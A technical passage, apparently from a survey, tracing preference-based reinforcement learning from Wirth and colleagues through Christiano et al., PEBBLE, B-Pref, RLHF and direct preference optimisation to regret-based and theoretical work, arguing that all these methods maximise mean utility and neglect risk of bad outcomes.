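They set $\gamma$ to 0.98, so each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 2 per cent. The judge still compares whole trajectories, and fitting the weights divides the credit among the states. Most earlier methods for tasks with continuous states and actions needed a model of how the environment responds. With a reward for each state, the learner could improve its policy from its own experience alone.

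Wirth and colleagues fitted the weights in two ways. The simpler one is a linear program, which maximises the sum of the utility gaps in favour of the preferred trajectories, keeps every weight between −1 and 1, and counts a gap in the wrong direction double. The other is a Bayesian method that strongly favours weights that get the direction of each preference right, slightly favours those that make the gap large, and needs 200,000 samples per fit. The sampling took between 80 and 150 seconds. The linear program took less than a tenth of a second and still performed well in all the tasks.

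To improve the policy, the learner estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each state, then makes the better actions more probable. A limit on how much the policy can change in one round stops it from settling on a single behaviour too early, since comparisons between near-identical trajectories would be uninformative. In each round, the learner runs ten new trajectories, picks the most promising under the new utility, and asks the judge to compare one of these with the best trajectory so far.

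On a difficult version of the two-link robot task, this method reached a median score of −211 after 15 rounds. An earlier method by Wirth and Fürnkranz, which learned preferences between actions, reached −385 under the same conditions. The programmed judge used the task's existing score, so the experiment measured how quickly the learner could recover a known objective. Wirth and colleagues call the fitted function a "utility" because the estimate drifts as new answers come in, and they add that "it is not used to model risk or threshold effects".

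### The general loop

In their survey, Wirth and colleagues combined the utility-based methods into one procedure:

1. Run the current policy from several starting states to produce trajectories.
2. Choose two of them and ask the judge which is better.
3. Refit the utility function to all the answers so far.
4. Compute a new policy that maximises the expected trajectory utility, and return to step 1.

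Step 3 brings the main gain, because once the learner has a utility function, it can score any new trajectory without asking the judge. Each of the judge's answers helps to score all later trajectories, unlike in Busa-Fekete and colleagues' evolutionary search. However, errors in the fitted utility carry over to the policy.

Step 4 has a second advantage if the utility is a sum of rewards for single steps, because the learner can then use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Nearly all of these algorithms maximise expected total reward, which in this case is mean utility. But this only works if the judge values a trajectory as a sum over steps. Fürnkranz and colleagues' rule for cancer patients compared the highest toxicity over six months, which is not a sum over months. A patient with a toxicity of 1 every month and one with 2 in three months and 0 in the other three have the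 same total but different maxima. A sum could only capture the difference if the state also recorded the highest toxicity so far.

The survey lists several loss functions for step 3. They all penalise a utility that contradicts the judge, but they differ in how they treat a utility that agrees. Below are three of them, for different utility gaps in favour of the trajectory that the judge preferred:

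| Loss function | Gap −2 | Gap 0.5 | Gap 2 | Gap 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking support vector machine | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear program of 2016 | 4 | −0.5 | −2 | −10 |
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | 2.13 | 0.47 | 0.13 | under 0.0001 |

Widening a utility gap beyond 1 does not improve the support vector machine's objective, but it always improves the linear program's, which pushes the weights towards their limits of −1 and 1. The two methods can therefore produce utilities with different spacing from the same answers. The spacing does not affect how the learner ranks single trajectories, but it does affect the mean utility of a policy.

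The survey contains little argument for maximising the mean. Wirth and colleagues say it is unclear how the loss in step 3 relates to the quality of the policy, because the policy's results depend on how the environment behaves and the utility does not. They write that researchers nevertheless assume that a higher expected utility leads to trajectories the judge prefers. They justify using a single number in one sentence: "A scalar utility function always exists provided that there are no incomparable trajectory pairs". They cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book for this, although the utility theorem in that book is about choices between lotteries. In a footnote, they warn that their utility function may differ from those of utility theory.

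They come closest to the problem of risk when they discuss how to combine many preferences. In their general formula, the loss of a policy $\pi$ is

$$L(\pi,\zeta)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,L(\pi,\zeta_i)$$

where $\zeta_i$ is one preference, $L(\pi,\zeta_i)$ is the loss for failing to respect it, and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. Normally, they argue, preferences about the best trajectories should have the greatest weight, because the policy should produce trajectories that no other trajectory beats. Preventing major accidents could call for more weight on high-risk trajectories, as noted earlier, but "all available approaches disregard this problem". They add that the methods mostly ask about trajectories that are nearly the best, which has a similar effect to giving those trajectories more weight.

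That practice is a problem for anyone worried about accidents. As the policy improves, the judge sees fewer bad trajectories, so the learner estimates the utilities of the worst outcomes from few answers. Giving those answers more weight would improve the estimate of how bad an accident is, but the learner would still maximise average utility. In the earlier example of the steady and bold policies, it would still choose bold even with an exact utility for bold's bad outcome.

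### Deep networks and short clips

By 2017, deep neural networks could learn to play video games from the screen image, but they needed far more experience than a person could watch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) adapted the loop to such networks. Akrour and colleagues had tested their methods on small, low-dimensional problems. The 2017 paper moved to simulated robots with dozens of joints and movements to control, and to Atari games with no hand-made features. It also used non-experts, most of them contractors who received a one- or two-sentence description of each task.

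These judges compared clips of one to two seconds instead of whole episodes. A judge could choose either clip, call them equally good, or answer "can't tell". A tie counted as half a preference for each clip, and the program discarded every "can't tell", so incomparable pairs did not affect the result. The two clips usually started from different situations, which makes the answers harder to interpret, so the contractors were instructed to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and judge only what happened in the clip. They took three to five seconds per answer on average.

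The reward model is a neural network that predicts a reward $\hat r(o,a)$ for each observation $o$ and action $a$. Christiano and colleagues defined the utility of a clip $\sigma$ as the sum of its predicted rewards, $U(\sigma)=\sum_t \hat r(o_t,a_t)$, and fitted the network to the judges' answers with the Bradley–Terry model and its logistic loss. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, since judges sometimes click the wrong clip even when the choice is obvious. This keeps the predicted probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, so the loss for any one answer cannot exceed 3. Without this assumption, a wrong click on a pair whose utilities differ by 10 would produce a loss of about 10 and could distort the fit.

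They trained three such networks, each on a different random sample of the answers, then put their predictions on the same scale and averaged them. To choose which questions to ask, the program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and sent the judges those for which the networks' predictions differed most.

The agent trained on the predicted rewards, so Christiano and colleagues were, in their words, "left with a traditional reinforcement learning problem". They used two standard algorithms, trust region policy optimization for the robots and advantage actor-critic for the games, both of which maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards. Training the agent, collecting answers and fitting the reward model all happened at the same time, so the judges kept seeing the agent's latest behaviour.

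| Task | Human answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated-robot tasks | 700 each | close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | substantial learning on most, mixed against the true reward |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | moves forward on one leg |
| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro | about 1,300 | stays level for much of the time |

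The last three tasks had no reward function, and Christiano and colleagues gave the answers themselves. The backflips took them less than an hour. The tasks in the first two rows had a true reward, which they hid from the agent and used to measure success. They also ran these tasks with a programmed judge that always preferred the clip with more of the true reward. On the robot tasks, training on 1,400 programmed answers gave slightly better results than training on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also credited behaviour that usually leads to success. In most robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as programmed ones to equally useful. Human answers were clearly better for a four-legged robot, because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

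The Atari results were more uneven. In BeamRider and Pong, training on 3,300 programmed answers worked nearly as well as training on the true score. In Seaquest and Qbert, the agent got near that level but learned more slowly, and in Space Invaders and Breakout it never reached it. Human answers usually worked as well as the same number of programmed answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as a set of programmed answers 40 per cent smaller. Christiano and colleagues suggest several causes for the shortfall, including mistakes, disagreements between contractors and the irregular pace at which answers arrived. With human answers, the Qbert agent failed to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human answers worked better than the true score because an untrained agent rarely overtakes a car by chance, and people rewarded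 any progress towards overtaking.

Christiano and colleagues did only one run per task with human answers, compared with three or five in the other conditions, so small differences between people and the programmed judge may be due to chance. They report that training on the learned reward tended to be less stable and more variable than training on the true reward, with comparable mean performance. They plotted average reward over many episodes or frames, which doesn't show how often a trained policy did very badly.

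They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. In some tasks, choosing questions by the networks' disagreement gave worse results than choosing them at random. Clips worked much better than single frames. The method failed most clearly when they collected all the answers at the start and then left the reward model unchanged. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played very long rallies. The early answers covered only the behaviour of an untrained agent, so the reward model was unreliable for situations the agent reached later.

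Short clips made the method affordable. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, but used less than ten times as much human time. They estimated that the answers for one Atari game cost about \$36 at the American minimum wage, and the computing about \$25. At those prices, they saw little to gain from reducing the number of answers further. Researchers later applied the same method to larger robot tasks and to language models.

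The clips also limited what the judges could express about bad outcomes. The instructions for BeamRider described shooting enemy ships as "good" and getting shot as "very bad", but a click records only which clip is better. If one clip shows a hit on an enemy and the other shows the agent getting shot, the judge picks the first whether getting shot is slightly bad or disastrous. The reward model can learn the difference only from clips that mix the two, such as when a judge prefers an uneventful clip to one in which the agent shoots two ships and then gets shot. Even then, the answer shows how many hits would make up for getting shot when both are certain, but not what chance of getting shot the judge would accept for more hits. The training algorithm settles that trade-off by averaging.

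## 2017–2026: the same objective in robots and language models

After Christiano and colleagues trained agents on people's choices between short clips, other researchers turned their method into shared software and a benchmark. AI companies used a version of it to train language models, including ChatGPT. The learning algorithms changed a good deal, but the objective was still to maximise mean utility.

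### Getting more from each answer

Christiano and colleagues used *on-policy* algorithms, which learn from the current policy's latest behaviour and then discard that experience. *Off-policy* algorithms store old experience and reuse it many times. In PbRL, however, the stored rewards go out of date because every new batch of answers changes the reward model. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solved this by relabelling, which means recalculating the reward for every stored step whenever the reward model changes. Abdelkareem and colleagues consider the computation this requires the method's main limitation.

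PEBBLE also has the agent explore for 10,000 steps before the judge sees any clips, because a judge can hardly say which of two clips of an untrained agent's random movements is better. During these steps, the agent's reward is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and one of the nearest states it has already visited. It therefore looks for unfamiliar states, and the judge's first clips show more varied behaviour. The agent then maximises its expected return under the learned reward, with a bonus for varying its actions.

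On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched the same algorithm trained on the true reward after 1,400 answers from a programmed judge. The 2017 method, rebuilt with a newer on-policy algorithm, did worse than that algorithm trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 answers. Lee and colleagues also judged clips themselves, and taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 answers, compared with the 900 Christiano and colleagues had used. In another test, a two-legged robot earned the maximum score from a hand-written reward while walking on one leg. When trained on 200 human answers instead, it learned to walk on both. That result favours comparisons over hand-written rewards, but it is not evidence for or against averaging the comparisons.

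### A benchmark that scores the average

Most experiments of this kind used a programmed judge that never made mistakes. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with six simulated judges, five of which each differ from this ideal in one way.

| Judge | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | always prefers the clip with more true reward |
| Stochastic | follows the Bradley–Terry model |
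| Mistake | gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time |
| Skip | declines to compare two clips that both earn little |
| Equal | calls two clips with similar rewards equally good |
| Myopic | counts each step 10 per cent less than the step after it |

PEBBLE and the 2017 method often did badly with the stochastic and mistaken judges. On a four-legged walking task, the judges that could skip a question or declare a tie were more useful than the oracle.

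The benchmark's score is the average true return of the trained agent, divided by the average return of an agent trained directly on the true reward. For tasks where a robot arm handles objects, the score is the success rate. If the hidden true rewards are those of the earlier steady and bold policies, with means of 5 and 5.8, an agent trained on them learns the bold policy. A PbRL method that also learns the bold policy scores 1, and one that learns the steady policy scores 5/5.8, or 0.86, so protecting against the worst outcome lowers the score by 14 per cent. A cautious method can do well only if the hidden reward already penalises the bad outcome enough to change the mean.

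Lee and colleagues summarise ten training runs by the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs. Leaving them out makes comparisons between methods more stable, but a method that fails completely in two runs out of ten can score the same as one that never fails. The judges also have no attitude to risk. They compare only the rewards in the two clips, so a method designed to learn a person's caution could not learn it from their choices.

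### One response as a whole trajectory

In RLHF for language models, a trajectory is one complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The model writes the response word by word, but the reward model scores it as a whole, as if it were a single action. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this application of RLHF arguably the most impactful use of rewards learned from human preferences.

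A developer first fits a reward model $r(x,y)$ to the comparisons, then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the mean reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x))$ over the policy's own responses, and is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities. The factor $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. B-Pref uses the same letter for the judge's consistency, which is unrelated. Developers add the penalty because a reward model always has some error, and a policy that moves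 far from the reference can exploit it.

### Deriving direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to aim for the same optimum without fitting a separate reward model or running reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) outlines the argument, which goes as follows for a single prompt.

1. Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one:

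$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The expectation enters here, because each response's reward counts in proportion to its probability.

2. Define a new policy that reweights the reference model by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

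The number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this policy into the first equation gives $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy and the divergence is never negative, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

3. Solve the definition of $\pi^*$ for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

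4. Put this reward into the Bradley–Terry model. The judge compares two responses to the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. If $y_w$ is the response that the judge preferred and $y_l$ is the other, the probability of that answer is

$$P(y_w\succ y_l)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

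5. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the language model in training, and adjust the model to make the judges' actual answers as probable as possible.

Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, their rewards are 2 and 0, and β is 1. The exponential weights are 7.39 and 1, so the best policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Dividing each probability by its reference value of 0.5 and taking logarithms gives 0.57 and −1.43, which differ by 2, the original reward gap.

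The method maximises a mean, even though the training loss in step 5 contains no reward and no average over the policy's responses, because the exponential formula in step 2 is the solution to the averaging problem in step 1. If a developer replaced the mean reward with CVaR, as some later versions of RLHF do, the best policy would generally have a different form.

*Direct Preference Optimization* reports results similar to or better than those of existing RLHF methods, with almost no tuning. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the direct method also avoids training a separate reward model, which can do great harm to the policy if trained badly. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) defend separate reward models in *PAWS*, arguing that direct methods struggle on tasks that require complex reasoning and when comparisons are scarce.

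### What the divergence penalty leaves out

The divergence penalty might look like a safeguard against bad outcomes, since it discourages extreme changes to the model. But it depends only on how the probabilities of responses have changed, and it ignores how good or bad those responses are. Suppose the reference model gives four responses equal probability, and their rewards are 9, 5, 5 and 1. Two policies change these probabilities as follows:

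| Reward of response | 9 | 5 | 5 | 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Second policy | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5 |

The two policies have the same mean reward and the same divergence from the reference, so the objective ranks them equally for any β, even though the first policy gives the worst response four times as often as the second.

A heavier penalty can make harm more likely, because it keeps the policy closer to a reference model that sometimes gives harmful responses. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response 1 per cent of the time, with a reward of −5, and all its other responses have a reward of 0. By the formula in step 2, the best policy gives the harmful response about once in 15,000 times if β is 1, but about once in 270 times if β is 5. As β grows further, the probability approaches the reference model's 1 per cent.

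The penalty may also fail to limit damage from errors in the reward model, which is its purpose. Suppose the reference model gives a nonsensical response once in a million times, and the reward model wrongly scores it at 1,000. Raising that response's probability to 1 per cent adds about 10 to the mean reward but only about 0.08 to the divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved a general version of this problem. If the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, so that very large errors are rare but not rare enough, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model. With *light-tailed* errors, loosening the penalty lets the best policies become arbitrarily useful. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to have light tails, so the problem is more a risk for future rewards than for the ones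 they tested.

### Whether people judge rewards or decisions

Knox and colleagues reject the usual assumption that judges compare summed rewards, and argue that people look instead at how good the decisions were. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected total reward that an agent can get from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the highest it can get if it first takes action $a$. They define the regret of a clip as

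$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

and make the chance of preferring a clip a logistic function of how much lower its regret is. This clip regret measures one stretch of behaviour, whereas regret in learning theory usually means the total shortfall of all the policies that a learner tries.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives the example of an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a judge who adds up rewards would choose at random. The second clip has a regret of 4, since each wrong step wastes one move and requires another to undo it. The first has a regret of 0, so a judge who compares regret would prefer it with probability 0.98.

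To test the idea, Knox and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare short clips of a delivery van driving around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road. The workers first learned these amounts and drove the van themselves. Excluding people who seemed not to understand the task left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. On comparisons not used for fitting, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the three methods typically gave the observed answer a probability of about 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50, respectively. The regret model predicted better than summed reward, but neither predicted individual answers well.

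The difference mattered most when the learner had few comparisons. With roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to a nearly optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to a nearly optimal policy, though the regret model's policies were usually slightly better. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than choosing actions at random without them.

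The dispute matters less outside short clips. The two models make identical predictions when the trajectories are complete, start in the same state, and involve no chance. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) adds that the main RLHF method for language models follows from either model, and that summed reward remains more common because it is simpler to use.

The two models differ when outcomes depend on chance. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action that earns 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. The risky action has the higher mean if the win is 11, but not if it is 9. A judge who compares outcomes without error prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss in both cases, so nobody can tell from these answers which action has the higher mean. A judge who follows the regret model prefers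 the risky action whenever the win exceeds 10, even after seeing it lose.

Under this model, PbRL still maximises the mean, because Knox and colleagues define a good decision as one that maximises expected reward. However, the learner could adopt a judge's caution. If a cautious judge rejects the gamble when the win is 11 dollars, the learner will fit a reward below 10 for the win (keeping the loss at −10) and will then reject the gamble too, even though accepting it maximises the mean payoff in dollars. This requires a judge who knows the odds and can disregard how the clip turned out. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the researcher asks. The delivery task involved no chance, so their data cannot show which of the two people would judge in a gamble.

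### Segments and uncertainty in 2026

Taranovic and colleagues (2026) built on the regret model. They fit an *advantage* to each step, the negative of its regret, using comparisons between segments of up to 64 steps. These comparisons only constrain the sum for each segment, yet most PbRL algorithms then use the fitted numbers one step at a time to improve the policy. PAWS keeps to whole segments in both stages. It starts from a fixed collection of recorded segments and looks for a new distribution over them that maximises the mean advantage without moving too far from the original. The solution is

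$$p^*(\tau)\propto p_D(\tau)\,e^{A(\tau)/\lambda}$$

where $p_D$ is the distribution of the recorded segments, $A(\tau)$ is a segment's total advantage, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the method favours the best ones. This is the formula from step 2 above, with recorded behaviour in place of the reference model. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those from better segments.

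The table shows average success rates on ten simulated robot-arm tasks. Where there are two numbers, they are for two neural network designs.

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 51% and 52% | 78% and 78% |
| Same approach, step by step | 40% and 44% | 67% and 63% |
| Best competing method | 50% | 73.5% |
| Imitating all recorded behaviour | 46% | 57% |

The second row is the clearest evidence for the mismatch argument, because it differs from PAWS only in how the policy uses the fitted advantages. An expert policy supplied the comparisons. In a smaller test, ten people each made 50 comparisons per task on two tasks, and PAWS again had the highest average success rates, though its lead on one task was small. Taranovic and colleagues note that PAWS works less well when good and bad actions alternate, because it gives every action in a segment the same weight.

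The exponential formula can also favour gambles more than the mean does. A language model chooses every word of its response, so it can in principle produce any distribution over responses. A robot chooses its actions, but chance also affects their outcomes. Suppose half the recorded segments come from the steady policy and half from the bold one, the fitted numbers equal the segments' utilities, and λ is 1. After reweighting, 87 per cent of the weight falls on bold segments, almost all of it on those with the good outcome, so a policy that imitates them will usually be bold. If bold's bad outcome were −20 instead of −5, its mean would fall below steady's, but the share would still be 87 per cent. Correct advantages would avoid this problem because they measure the quality of a decision rather than its outcome, but it would return if the judge rewarded lucky outcomes.

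Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, worked on a different problem, the waste of collecting uninformative behaviour. Their agent learns several models each of the reward, of how the environment responds, and of the long-term value of actions. It then imagines possible courses of action and picks the one with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\mu^r_t+\lambda_r\sigma^r_t+\lambda_d\sigma^d_t\big)+\gamma^H\big(\mu^q_H+\lambda_q\sigma^q_H\big)\right]$$

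Here $\mu^r$ and $\mu^q$ are the average predictions for reward and long-term value. The three $\sigma$ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the environment and the value, mostly by how much the models disagree, and each $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus for that uncertainty. The agent carries out the first action of the plan, then plans again. When choosing questions for the judge, it similarly prefers pairs of segments that have high predicted reward and that the reward model is uncertain about. Once it has asked all the questions it is allowed, it stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

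On ten robot-arm tasks with a simulated judge, UBP2's success rate averaged 76 per cent over training. A version without the uncertainty bonuses or the new way of choosing questions averaged 63 per cent, and two earlier methods that do not plan averaged 61 and 62 per cent. Removing only the new way of choosing questions lowered UBP2's average to 69 per cent, while removing only the bonus for reward uncertainty barely changed it, at 75.5 per cent. As in B-Pref, each task's score is an interquartile mean across runs.

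Nabail and colleagues motivate their method partly by unsafe environments, where every trial is risky. But the bonuses draw the agent towards actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict, so if two plans have the same predicted reward, it tries the less certain one. This speeds up learning, and an accident in a simulator does no harm. The final objective is still the expected discounted return, so the method reduces uncertainty about the mean but gives no weight to the spread of outcomes around it.

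### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can supply the reward by checking a mathematical answer against the known solution or running code against tests, so nobody has to compare responses. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, its mean is the pass rate. Comparisons remain useful for qualities that are hard to check automatically, such as tone or clarity.

A designer can also combine checks with fitted preferences. In the framework of Yu and colleagues, the designer writes pass–fail tests that define the goal and numerical measures that guide learning. A program uses the test results to decide which of two trajectories is closer to passing them all. The learner fits a utility to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, as it would with a person's answers. Yu and colleagues report that agents trained this way matched or outperformed those trained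 on hand-written rewards in simulated control tasks.

The stated goal is stricter than a high average. The expected number of passes on $m$ tests must equal $m$, so every trajectory must pass every test, apart from events of probability zero. A policy that fails a safety test one time in ten does not qualify, however well it does otherwise. But the learner pursues this goal by maximising the mean of the fitted utility, plus a bonus for varied behaviour. If no policy can pass every test every time, the choice between frequent small failures and rare large ones again depends on the spacing of the fitted utilities.

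## 2019–2026: what the average makes provable

Few of the methods described so far came with a proof of how close the learner would get to the best policy or how many comparisons it would need. Theorists have supplied such proofs since 2019, and nearly all of them rely on a property of the mean that most other criteria lack.

### Why the mean is easy to work with

Expectation is *linear*, so the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and the mean of a mixture is the weighted average of the means. A policy that tosses a coin before each episode to choose between steady and bold yields 7 with probability 0.45, 5 with probability 0.5 and −5 with probability 0.05.

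| Criterion | Steady | Bold | Average of the two | Coin-toss policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| CVaR at 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR at 0.05 | 5 | −5 | 0 | −5 |

The last two columns always agree for the mean, but their agreement for CVaR at level 0.1 is a coincidence. At level 0.05, the worst twentieth of the coin-toss policy's episodes are all bad outcomes, so its CVaR is as low as the bold policy's, even though it plays safe half the time.

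This matters because every policy in an uncertain environment produces mixtures. If a trajectory's utility is the sum of its step rewards, a learner can find the best policy by working backwards from the end of the episode. Let $V_t(s)$ be the highest mean utility that the learner can still collect from state $s$ at step $t$. Then

$$V_t(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big]$$

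The *Bellman equation* expresses the value of a state as the next reward plus the average value of the states that may follow. With 10 states, 5 actions and 6 steps, there are about $10^{42}$ ways to assign an action to each state at each step, but the recursion evaluates only 300 combinations of state, action and step.

The same recursion fails for the CVaR of the whole trajectory. Suppose chance tosses the coin instead of the policy, and the first step leads either to a state with steady's outcome or to one with bold's. At level 0.05, the two states have CVaRs of 5 and −5, which average 0, but the CVaR at the start is −5. Fixing the threshold $b$ in the CVaR formula leaves an expectation, so the learner can still maximise CVaR by solving an averaging problem for each $b$ and keeping the best result. But the state must then also record the utility collected so far, which makes the problem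 larger.

Linearity also helps learners whose policies are neural networks, with too many states for a table. They improve the policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises mean utility fastest. If $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, that direction is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[U(\tau)]=\mathbb{E}\Big[U(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big]$$

The transition probabilities drop out because they do not depend on $\theta$. The right-hand side is an average over trajectories, so the learner can estimate it by running a few, computing the bracketed expression for each and taking the mean. The estimate is correct on average even with a single trajectory. Both algorithms that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 improve their policies this way.

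CVaR has a gradient too, but estimating it requires knowing which trajectories belong to the worst fraction. Suppose a learner runs the coin-toss policy ten times to estimate its CVaR at 0.05. The worst twentieth of ten trajectories is half a trajectory, so the estimate is the lowest utility in the sample. About 60 per cent of these samples contain no bad outcome, so the estimates average about 1, although the true value is −5.

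Theorists rely most on a third consequence. Suppose that utility is a weighted sum of trajectory features, $U(\tau)=\langle w,\phi(\tau)\rangle$, as it was for Akrour and colleagues. Then the mean utility of a policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[U(\tau)]=\langle w,\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[\phi(\tau)]\rangle$$

The expected features depend only on the policy and the environment, and the weights depend only on the judge. Suppose one treatment shrinks the tumour by 0.8 on average, with a mean peak toxicity of 1.1, and another shrinks it by 0.5 on average, with a mean peak toxicity of 0.6. If the judge's weights are 2 for shrinkage and −1 for toxicity, the first treatment has a mean utility of 0.5 and the second 0.4. The learner has to find only the two weights, however many policies it compares.

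### Drawing plausible rewards at random

Novoseller and colleagues gave what they believed to be the first regret guarantee for PbRL, for an algorithm called Dueling Posterior Sampling. They assumed that there are finitely many states and actions, and that a trajectory's utility is the sum of the utilities of its steps.

1. It draws one set of transition probabilities and one set of step rewards from its current beliefs, then uses the Bellman recursion to compute the policy that would be best if both were true. It does this twice, independently.
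2. It runs each of the two policies for one episode, and the judge compares the trajectories.
3. It updates its beliefs about the transitions by counting what happened. For the rewards, it uses a linear regression that relates the judge's answer to the difference in how often the two trajectories visited each combination of state and action.

While the learner is unsure, the two draws produce different policies, which makes the comparison informative. As it becomes more certain, both draws lead to the same good policy. Comparisons make the analysis harder than numerical rewards would, because the learner incurs regret for both trajectories but learns only from the difference between them.

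The proof replaces the Bradley–Terry curve with a straight line, so the judge prefers the first trajectory with probability 1/2 plus a constant $c$ times the utility gap. By linearity, a policy's win rate against another is 1/2 plus $c$ times the gap in their mean utilities, so ranking by wins gives the same order as ranking by mean utility. With $c=0.04$, bold wins 53 per cent of comparisons against steady, compared with 79 per cent under Bradley–Terry. If bold's bad outcome were −20, a straight-line judge with a suitably smaller $c$ would prefer steady slightly more often than bold, while a Bradley–Terry judge would still prefer bold 79 per cent of the time.

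With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps in total, the regret grows no faster than

$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$$

Regret at most doubles when the number of steps quadruples, so the average regret per step goes to zero. To show this, Novoseller and colleagues compare the squared regret in each round with the information gained about which policy is best. In the long run, this ratio is at most $SA/2$ for either of the two policies. The total information is at most the logarithm of the number of possible policies, so the learner can't keep making large mistakes. However, the bound is asymptotic, so it does not cover any particular number of rounds.

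The algorithm is practical for small problems. In three simulated tasks, the largest with a grid of 100 states, it did much better than an earlier preference-based method and came close to a learner that saw the true reward at every step. In a task where a small reward nearby distracts the agent from a large one further away, the algorithm mostly did better when the judge made some mistakes. With a nearly perfect judge, it had more difficulty moving on from the small reward.

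### A finite number of comparisons

*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) bounds how many comparisons a learner needs to find a policy whose mean utility is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Comparisons don't reveal the rewards, so the learner can't use the Bellman equation directly, but it can still work backwards through the episode. With a simulator that can start from any state, the method begins at the last step. In each state, it tries pairs of actions, has the judge compare the results, and keeps the winning action. It then moves back one step and repeats the comparisons, following the actions it has already chosen for the later steps.

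This resembles the policy iteration of Fürnkranz and colleagues, who had left open when such local preferences lead to a policy that is optimal overall. Xu and colleagues supply a condition. Whenever one policy has a higher mean utility than another from some state, it must also win more than half of the comparisons, by a margin proportional to the difference:

$$P(\pi_1\succ\pi_2)-\tfrac12\;\ge\;C_0\,\big(V^{\pi_1}-V^{\pi_2}\big)$$

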